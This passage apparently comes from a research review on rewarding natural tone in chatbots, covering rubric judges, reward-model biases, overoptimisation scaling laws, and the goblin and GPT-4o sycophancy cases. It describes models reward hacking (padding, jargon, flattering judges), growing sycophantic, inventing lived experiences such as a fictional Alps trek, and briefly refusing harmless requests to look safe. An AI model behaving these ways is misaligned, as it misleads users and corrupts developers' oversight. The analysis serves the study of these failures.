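| Six fixed criteria, changing weights | 41.6 |
| Changing criteria, equal weights | 64.2 |
| Changing criteria and weights | 91.4 |

These scores depend on which model judges the conversations. The full version succeeded in 72% of conversations with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 88% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% with GPT-5.5, though it ranked above the earlier methods with all three. Fifteen human annotators with backgrounds related to psychology also preferred it. They chose its replies 51.5% of the time and those of two earlier systems about 24% of the time each.

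The rubrics favoured the reply that people preferred in only 59% of 166 new pairs. They favoured the other reply in 29% and tied on the rest. Huang, Han and colleagues also warn that a reward which adapts to a user's emotional state can make an agent more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend monitoring for manipulation and over-reliance.

### Tone of voice

A voice agent can choose the right words and still sound robotic because of its pitch or timing. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) built separate sets of preference pairs for what the agent says, its audio quality, its intelligibility and how closely its emotion matches a human speaker's. In the last three sets, both replies in a pair contain identical words, so they differ only in sound. They made about 166,000 pairs from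 recorded telephone conversations and trained on them with DPO.

| Training | Content, 0–10 | Audio quality | Word errors | Emotion rank (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.18 | 2.16 | 6.1% | 2.29 |
| Separate model for each quality | 6.33 | 3.06 | 3.3% | 1.98 |
| All four together | 6.33 | 2.85 | 1.7% | 3.00 |

Training for each of the four qualities separately improved that quality. Training for all four together kept most of the gains but made the emotional match worse than before training. Arora and colleagues suspect that the reward for content favours safe, generic replies, which leave little to be expressive about. They pooled the four datasets for the combined training, and suggest that explicitly weighing the goals against one another might work better.

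The audio scores came from UTMOS, an automatic estimate of speech quality. Such measures may be unreliable. Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, a report from Meta's Superintelligence Labs, tested a later version of UTMOS against human ratings of conversational speech. The correlation was slightly negative on one dataset and at most 0.25 on another. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the recordings and five rated examples, its ratings had correlations of −0.05 and 0.14. Human raters don't agree especially well either. When the researchers split each recording's raters into two groups, the groups' averages had a correlation of 0.53.

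Meta's raters had scored each recording for overall human-likeness and for intonation, pacing, pronunciation, the strength and suitability of its expression, and sounds such as breaths and hesitations. To automate this, Shen and colleagues measured the pitch, loudness and length of every vowel and had GPT-4o write explanations linking those measurements to the human ratings. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce such an explanation, followed by scores, from the recording alone. Its scores correlated with the raters' at 0.40 on recordings like its training data and at 0.47 on conversations from a different speech model. Leaving pitch out of the explanations lowered the correlation on those conversations by more than 0.12.

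They then used these scores and content scores as the reward in RL on an in-house speech model, with 9,200 spoken prompts. Human listeners preferred the RL version for naturalness in 82% of comparisons and the SFT version in 12%. The RL version also won on tone, by 74% to 18%. This is the strongest evidence here that a reward for naturalness can work, because people rather than the reward model judged the outcome. The listeners compared only how the speech sounded, so the result doesn't show whether the answers stayed as accurate.

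Even a correlation of 0.47 can support such a clear preference, because training averages over thousands of rollouts and random errors in the scores largely cancel out. Systematic errors don't cancel, which is why WorldPM's bias toward length did so much more damage than its error rate alone would explain.

### Sounding human and being honest

Huang and colleagues illustrate Rubicon's style with the question "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The original Qwen model replied that it doesn't experience emotions or personal moments as people do. It then suggested times the user might have felt alive, such as when laughing with friends, and asked for the user's story. Rubicon described the third day of a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, with numb fingers, burning lungs and snow that gave way at the edge of a drop.

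No such trek took place. The paper presents the answer as an example of greater human-likeness. The invention would be harmless in a novel or agreed role-play, but nothing in the question called for fiction, and a user who wanted to know what they were talking to would have been misled.

The answer is also a poor example of plain narrative. It calls the narrator's body "a symphony of ache" and each step "a testament to the fragile, glorious act of living", and "a testament to" is one of the best-known verbal tics of language models. It does offer what the rubric rewards under content and detail, which is insight from lived experience and specific sensations. An AI has never walked in the mountains, so it can earn those points only by making something up. The original model's truthful answer would score poorly, partly because its list of suggestions is generic and partly because the model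 has no lived experience to describe.

Human-or-machine classifiers create the same incentive more directly. People almost never write that they are an AI, so an accurate classifier must score that statement near zero. It would rate "I know, mine went missing last month and I was furious" as a very human reply to the customer with the lost parcel. This matters a great deal for a support agent or a companion, which could deceive its users, but not for Gul and colleagues' simulated users, whose job is to imitate people and who deceive nobody.

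Much of the conflict comes from treating "natural" as "indistinguishable from a person". A reply such as "I'm an AI, so I can't really say. What about you?" is honest, short and free of stock phrases. To encourage such replies, a developer could leave questions about the agent's own life out of the tone reward, or add human-written answers to them in which the writer speaks as an AI. A developer could also add a veto on invented experiences, like Rubicon's veto on flattery, but it would be harder to write because the judge would have to tell a sincere question from a request for a story.

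In speech, part of the conflict may be easy to avoid. Meta's rubric includes the naturalness of breaths and hesitations, and an agent that says "um" is imitating a difficulty it may not have. When Shen and colleagues removed each quality in turn from their reward model's reasoning, those sounds contributed least to its predictions of human-likeness, while intonation and pacing contributed most. A developer could probably leave out the fake breathing with very little loss of naturalness.

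## How models exploit rewards for writing quality

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the developer wanted it to measure. In text, the result can look a lot like good writing. A padded answer looks thorough, and jargon can pass for expertise. Rubicon's invented trek would score well under a rubric that rewards lived experience and doesn't penalize making it up.

When a judge scores replies against written criteria (a rubric), reward hacking arises either because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tell these apart by giving the same rubric to stronger judges. If the stronger judges don't give the credit that the original judge gave, the original judge misapplied the rubric. If they give the same credit but judges without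 the rubric rate the reply worse than before, the rubric omits something important.

Four common habits show how this works for the shop's agent:

| Habit | Criterion | Reply | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Explains what happens next | One useful sentence among four paragraphs on tracking and returns | The rubric has no criterion for brevity |
| Headings | Organises the information clearly | A two-line answer under three headings | The rubric ignores what suits a chat |
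| Flattery | Responds warmly | "What a great question!" | Depends on whether praise counts as warmth |
| Confident jargon | Gives the cause of the delay | "Your consignment is subject to a carrier-side exception event." | The judge gave credit although the reply names no cause |

The flattery example shows that the wording of a criterion affects whether a failure counts as an omission in the criterion or an error by the judge. If the criterion were "acknowledges this customer's problem", crediting the compliment would clearly be the judge's mistake. More exact criteria therefore turn some omissions into judging errors, which helps only if the judge can apply such criteria.

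Shan and Shao use the term "linguistic reward hacking" for replies that satisfy a rubric's wording but violate its meaning. Besides padding, their examples include repeating the rubric's keywords, as in "I have ensured safety", and satisfying one criterion at the expense of another, such as refusing harmless requests to look safe. They present this classification as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

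A reward model has no written criteria, so two sources of failure are harder to separate. The model can learn the raters' preferences badly, or the preferences themselves can miss something, such as the harm done by a repeated apology.

### Rising reward, falling quality

Plotting true quality against reward would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled pairs of replies with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy's score continued to rise.

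They optimised in two ways, with RL and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Two formulas describe the gold score:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{init}}$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. (This $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient.) The RL formula peaks where its derivative is zero, at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at about 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7, and the gain is gone by $d = 7.4$.

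Ordinary random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score $\hat X$ is the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[\hat X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When the noise has the same variance as the gold score, each extra point from the proxy adds only half a point of real quality, but quality still rises. It can fall only if the noise is of a different kind or the proxy has errors that the policy can exploit, such as a bias toward long replies.

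Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't raise the gold score at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

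Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to methods in the DPO family, measuring quality by GPT-4's preferences, and the curve fit well. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

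$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. The reasoning treats training as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, $M$ comparisons can provide information on at most $2M$ replies, and a divergence of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$. Beyond $K \approx \log M$, the policy is optimising against information that the reward model doesn't have.

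By this formula, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. With their smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about equally well, so the evidence is stronger for diminishing returns than for the exact formula. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or by training a policy.

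All the gold-model experiments treat the gold model's score as the truth. They therefore measure the harm from a proxy's errors, but they can't show what happens when the gold standard itself leaves something out.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for both kinds of failure. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, 19,800 scientific ones, each with its own rubric. In each field they did one run with GPT-4o mini as the judge and one with the more accurate gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the replies against the same rubrics, but training did not use its scores.

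Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
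| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies had the same problem. In policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate under GPT-4o mini again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate could rise even if the policy found no new ways to exploit the judge. An unreliable judge will by chance credit some criteria it rejected at the previous check, and these chance credits make up more of the new credits once real improvement slows. The scores are better evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the judge's score kept rising, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, this model lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, while the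 model trained with gpt-oss-120b kept nearly all of its gain.

gpt-oss-120b was less clearly wrong in the 15–28% of cases where the panel rejected its new credits. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges with human experts, gpt-oss-120b scored about 80 on a 100-point measure of agreement and the panel members scored between 79 and 81, so the panel may have been wrong in some of those cases. GPT-4o mini agreed less with the experts, scoring 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

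### Three recurring errors

A language model sorted the 53,447 disputed credits by the reason for the error. The examples in this table transfer them to the parcel:

| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives a delivery date and says what to do if the parcel doesn't come | "It should arrive on Friday." |
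| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says that the customer can claim a refund | "We'll make sure you're looked after." |
| Matching the topic instead of the claim | 29.4% | Names the depot | "It's moving through our delivery network." |

Judges accepted partial answers despite instructions to give credit only when a reply met every part of a criterion. GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many disputed credits as gpt-oss-120b, the better judge, but the proportions of each kind of mistake were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria and requiring explicit statements should therefore help with either judge, although Mahmoud and colleagues did not test these changes.

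### When to stop training

Calling three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a diagnostic that needs no judge. It compares how a model writes with and without the rubric in its prompt, as Rezaei and colleagues' self-distillation does.

At each check, the current policy writes replies $y$ with the rubric $R$ in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable those replies are with and without the rubric, and average the difference per token:

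$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,R)}\left[\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi(y\mid x,R)}{|y|}\right]$$

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. Then $\Delta$ is −0.4. As RL trains the model to write without the rubric the way it would with it, $\Delta$ moves towards zero. If $\Delta$ stalls or moves away from zero, training has probably stopped helping.

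In all four runs, $\Delta$ rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with GPT-4o mini, the checkpoint with the highest $\Delta$ scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best available checkpoint, while the one chosen by the training judge's score fell 0.45 to 1.81 points below it.

The diagnostic compares the policy's replies with those the same model writes when it follows the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. If the rubric encourages padding, the comparison replies will be padded too.

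### A rubric that omits something important

Such a fault appeared in the medical run with gpt-oss-120b. The three panel members compared the trained model with the original on 500 questions. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of them. Without it, the same judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated individual qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
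|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the difference to what the rubrics rewarded. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward a reply for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 9% was on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of criteria satisfied from 28% to 43% for the first kind and lowered it from 52% to 50% for the second. The average reply grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

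Replies that met more of the rubric's criteria for what to include also tended to contain more false claims, but not a larger proportion of them. The model seems to have made mistakes at roughly the same rate as before while saying much more, which gave it more chances to be wrong. These are correlations, and the researchers have not retrained the model with a better-balanced rubric to see whether the problem goes away.

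The judges without the rubric weren't neutral either. Their instructions included conciseness among the qualities to rate and required them to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they count against the trained model, and no people took part in the comparison. The result is good evidence that the rubric and the judges' instructions reward different things, but weaker evidence that patients would prefer the original.

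### From medicine to tone

Neither field was a test of tone, and criteria for style and communication made up only 11% of the medical rubrics' weight. But the imbalance between inclusion and avoidance probably matters even more for tone, because robotic phrasing consists largely of unwanted additions, such as a stock apology, a needless heading or a lecture about ordering earlier. A rubric that gives points for sympathy and politeness encourages more of these additions, whereas Rubicon's veto on flattery discourages one.

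The judging errors probably carry over to tone as well. "I understand your frustration" is about sympathy, so a judge that matches topics will credit it with responding to the customer's feelings, even if the customer wasn't frustrated. Such errors are harder to check for in tone. Shaib and colleagues found that even professional editors barely agreed on which texts were slop, so there is no obvious panel of better judges to consult.

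### Length, format, flattery and vagueness

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models and LLM judges favour superficial features. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite about 100 replies to exaggerate it. The model then rewrote each reply again to remove the feature, so both versions in a pair had the same kind of editing. Three people judged each pair.

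On average, the four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. For vague replies and for jargon, they did worse than chance.

Models chose the reply with more structure, such as lists and headings, in 89.5% of cases, but people liked structure nearly as much, and the two disagreed only about 15% of the time. A reward model that favors headings has therefore learned the raters' preference correctly, even if a developer dislikes headings in a chat. LLM judges preferred the flattering version of a reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

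Some of these preferences may come from small imbalances in the training data. When only one reply in a training pair had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%, yet the trained models used jargon heavily.

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected reply had an exaggerated version of the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the effect varied:

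| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points |
| Lists and headings | +4.7 points |

The last two rows show overcorrections. The reward models' preference for flattery and structure had not been stronger than people's, so the new pairs made it too weak. For flattery this may not be a problem, since a developer might well want less of it than raters do.

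### Newer reward models and familiar style

Reward models can err by favouring short answers as well as long ones. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models choose between right and wrong answers to school maths problems. An older model was more likely to choose the right answer when that answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose a wordy right answer and sometimes preferred a short wrong one.

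All five reward models penalised answers that expressed doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They also favoured answers that agreed with the user. On questions that a model otherwise judged correctly, a wrong suggestion from the user led it to prefer the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

The researchers also tested whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. They measured how probable each of 4,800 replies was under one language model, compared with the median for nine others. This comparison measures how closely a reply resembles that model's writing rather than common prose. The correlations with reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models.

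This could help explain why stock phrases spread. Typicality bias favours text that is common in base models' output, where "testament to" is rare. A reward model that has learned to favour a tuned model's style could reward that model's phrases directly. However, some of the correlations were negative, and the measurement doesn't hold quality constant. If one model writes better replies, text that resembles its output will deserve higher rewards.

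Fein and colleagues' correction works inside the reward model. For length, they average its internal activations for wordy answers and for concise ones, and take the difference as a direction $\mathbf p$, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the activations $\mathbf h$ of every reply before the model computes a score:

$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - (\mathbf p^{\top}\mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

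This reduced the bias toward length and the bias against expressions of doubt, and average accuracy on a standard test fell by less than one point. In the older model, the correlation between length and reward dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. It didn't work for the bias toward agreeing with users, because removing that direction also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. Fein and colleagues consider familiar style similarly hard to separate from real quality.

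Neither team ran RL with its corrected reward models, so it remains unknown whether a policy would find other weaknesses to exploit.

### Repetition in stories

The most direct evidence on writing comes from *Rubric Curriculum RL*, in which Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. They first used a standard method in which a judge scores each story against a fixed rubric. The reward climbed nearly to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version levelled off at around 55% to 65%. The training also made one kind of robotic phrasing worse, as a score for repeated n-grams rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and stray non-English tokens appeared in some stories.

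The paper's own method, Rubric Curriculum RL, lowered the repetition score to 7.5. It differs from the standard method in two ways. First, a frozen copy of the original model compares stories instead of scoring them, and a story's reward on each criterion is the share of the other rollouts it beats. The average reward is therefore always one half, regardless of the stories' quality, so the policy can't raise it by finding a trick that works on every prompt. Second, the method introduces the 13 criteria gradually. It adds a new one every 100 steps and gives it half the total weight, while the earlier ones share the rest.

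Judging one criterion at a time also gives a clearer signal. Suppose a judge chooses between two stories based on a weighted sum of their differences on each criterion, and originality has a weight of $1/K$. One overall choice then provides roughly $1/K^2$ as much statistical information about originality as a direct comparison would. With 13 equally weighted criteria, that is about $1/169$ as much.

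GPT-5.2 judged how often each version beat the original model:

| | Fixed rubric | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| **Absolute scores** | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| **Comparisons** | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the improvement came from using comparisons. Adding criteria gradually helped only when combined with comparisons, and the order of the criteria mattered little, since three random orders did as well as the planned one or better. Motwani and colleagues give repetition scores only for the original model, the standard method and the full version of their own method, so it is unclear which change reduced repetition. Comparisons also take a lot of compute, since eight rollouts make 28 pairs, or 364 comparisons per prompt once all 13 criteria are in use.

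The interval of 100 steps came from a small experiment on overoptimisation. Models trained on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving on it throughout the 200-step run, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then declined.

Three professional annotators preferred stories from Rubric Curriculum RL to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. They did not compare these stories with the standard method's, so the evidence that the new method beats a fixed rubric comes from AI judges and the repetition score.

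## How tone rewards change behaviour they were not aimed at

A tone reward can improve tone as planned and still make other behaviour worse. Suppose the shop rewards its agent for warmth, and customers agree that the replies have become warmer. The agent may also have begun to promise refunds that the policy doesn't allow, because it's easier to sound warm when promising a refund than when refusing one. Nobody meant to reward the false promises, and a developer who looks only at warmth scores won't notice them.

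This is drift, a change during training away from the behaviour the developer intended. Recognising it requires knowing what the developer intended. A few companies have written down how their models should behave, including OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. The shop could manage with a page that tells the agent to apologise once, give the refund policy as it stands and say when it doesn't know something.

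Drift overlaps with reward hacking and with forgetting, but a developer would look for each in a different way:

| Change | Example at the shop | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The warmth score rises because every reply ends with "Sending love!", but customers don't find the agent any warmer | Have people rate the warmth |
| Forgetting | The agent can no longer work out the refund on a partly returned order | Ask it to do so in a plain test question |
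| Drift without either | The agent works out the refund correctly in a test, but tells upset customers that they'll get all their money back | Compare its replies to upset customers with the written policy |

The unwanted farewells are drift as well as reward hacking, since the shop never asked for them. The problem in the last row is the hardest to catch, because both the reward and the agent's abilities look fine.

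### Why a reward affects other behaviour

In theory, a tone reward should not affect conversations it was not aimed at. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective is determined separately for each conversation, and where every reply gets the same reward, the probabilities stay as they were before reinforcement learning. Rewarding playful replies only for customers who chose a playful agent would then change nothing for anyone else.

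Real training adjusts parameters that all conversations share. Suppose one step of plain policy-gradient training, with step size $\eta$, rewards reply $y$ in conversation $x$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of some other reply $y'$ in another conversation $x'$ changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y'\mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

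where $A(x,y)$ is the advantage of the rewarded reply. The dot product is positive if the parameter changes that make $y$ more likely in its conversation also make $y'$ more likely in the other one. A goblin joke for one user and a goblin joke for another probably rely on many of the same parameters, so a habit can spread to new contexts. If friendly wording and easy agreement share parameters, one trait can bring another with it. A KL penalty opposes such changes directly only in the conversations that the developer includes in training.

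### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models' habit of mentioning goblins spread from one context to others. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

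The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the analysis found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of these, "Nerdy", had a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) to use playful language and show enthusiasm for science. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

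OpenAI then compared outputs from RL training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with creature words higher. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the words, since a reply that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. The reward may have favoured playfulness, as intended, and encouraged goblins only as a by-product.

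The developers had applied this reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt, but over the course of training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. For instance, if goblins went from 1% to 4% of Nerdy replies, they might have gone from 0.01% to 0.04% of the others. An equal proportional rise means an equal rise in log-probability, as if training had made the word more likely by nearly the same factor with or without the prompt.

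OpenAI explains the growth across model generations by a feedback loop with five steps. The evidence for them is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers reward a playful style | Known, since they designed the reward |
| Some of the rewarded replies contain a distinctive tic | Measured in the audit of rewards |
| The tic becomes more common in rollouts | Measured, but the reward's role as the cause is inferred |
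| Developers reuse the model's rollouts as SFT data | Creature words were common in GPT-5.5's SFT data, but OpenAI doesn't trace them to particular rollouts |
| The next model uses the tic more readily | Inferred from a further rise in GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI could have tested the inferred steps by training one model without the Nerdy reward and another without the creature examples, but it reports no such experiment. The last step is the least certain. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality, as we would expect from the loop. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have affected it directly.

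The SFT data also overused other creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the model was instructed never to mention any of these creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

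### How little a reward needs to contain

The goblin reward at least showed a visible preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* suggests that a much fainter one can be enough. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with different hidden preferences, such as for elephants or tigers, scored a model's outputs during RL. The researchers split each reward into a shared part $c$, the average of two judges' scores, and a trait part $s$, half the difference between them, and trained on

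$$r = c + \alpha s$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is one judge's ordinary score. With $\alpha = 0$ the judges' preferences cancel out, and in the two settings tested the hidden trait no longer passed to the trained model. The trait had accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the rewards. Replacing the eight scores in each group by their ranks made no detectable difference, so the order of the scores was enough to pass on the trait. But the effect can be fragile, and in one setting it appeared with only one of three wordings of the judge's preference.

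For the shop, this means that an LLM judge's odd bias could carry over to the model being trained without anyone noticing it in the scores. GRPO makes this more likely because it magnifies small differences between scores.

How far a habit spreads varies a good deal. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites the goblins as a case of broad spread, but also cites studies in which describing a trait in the training prompt made it less common elsewhere. These findings may be compatible, because the Nerdy prompt described playfulness but didn't mention creatures, so it gave the model no reason to treat goblins as part of the role. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has rerun the training with a prompt that mentions creatures.

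### The GPT-4o update

A year before the goblins, OpenAI had released a model with a more serious drift, which affected what the model told people as well as how it spoke. Over 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong and changed the system prompt. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

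The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreement.

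A small example shows how this can happen. A customer insists, wrongly, that the shop promised next-day delivery. The main reward gives 0.8 to a polite correction and 0.3 to a reply that agrees. The thumbs reward gives 0.2 to the correction and 0.9 to the agreement. If the main reward has weight $w$ and the thumbs reward has weight $1-w$, the correction's lead is

$$0.5w - 0.7(1-w) = 1.2w - 0.7$$

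When the main reward's weight $w$ is 0.8, the correction leads the agreeable reply by 0.26. The lead falls to 0.14 at $w = 0.7$ and 0.02 at $w = 0.6$. At $w = 0.5$ the agreeable reply leads by 0.10, and training starts to favour it. If three separate changes each reduce $w$ from 0.8 by 0.1, a test of any one of them will find the correction still ahead, although the three together put the agreeable reply ahead.

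The average reward can be misleading too. In the optimum of the usual objective, RL multiplies the odds of a sycophantic reply by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{sycophantic}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid \text{other}\right]}$$

with both averages taken over the reference model's replies. The exponential gives the most weight to the highest rewards. Suppose half of the sycophantic replies score 2 and half score 0, while all the honest ones score 1.1. Honest replies are better on average. At $\beta = 10$ training makes sycophancy very slightly rarer, but at $\beta = 1$ the multiplier is about 1.4, so sycophancy grows. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. User feedback could easily have this shape, with some users delighted by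 flattery and others left cold.

OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. The release process didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the user trial and later called this the wrong decision.

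The users' approval is little reassurance, because the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward. Both included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to please people would do well in the trial. The model had got worse by the standard of the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

OpenAI's explanation of the causes is weaker than its account of the tests. It called the explanation an early assessment and published no results from versions of the model with one change removed, so the thumbs reward is a plausible cause but not an established one. Memory may have contributed in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

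### When users' reactions are the reward

Meta trained versions of one model that differed only in the weight on a user-reaction reward, an experiment missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can put on a message, which only about one message in a thousand gets. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and added its score to rewards for helpfulness and safety when training a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. At each step the model wrote four candidate replies and trained on the selected one, with a KL penalty.

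They tested the results on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version:

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain in hearts is uncertain, as the data are consistent with a gain of about 1% to 19%. The larger gain is well supported but less impressive in absolute terms. Per 100,000 replies, the most heavily trained version received about 28 more hearts and used "bye" in about 2,100 more replies.

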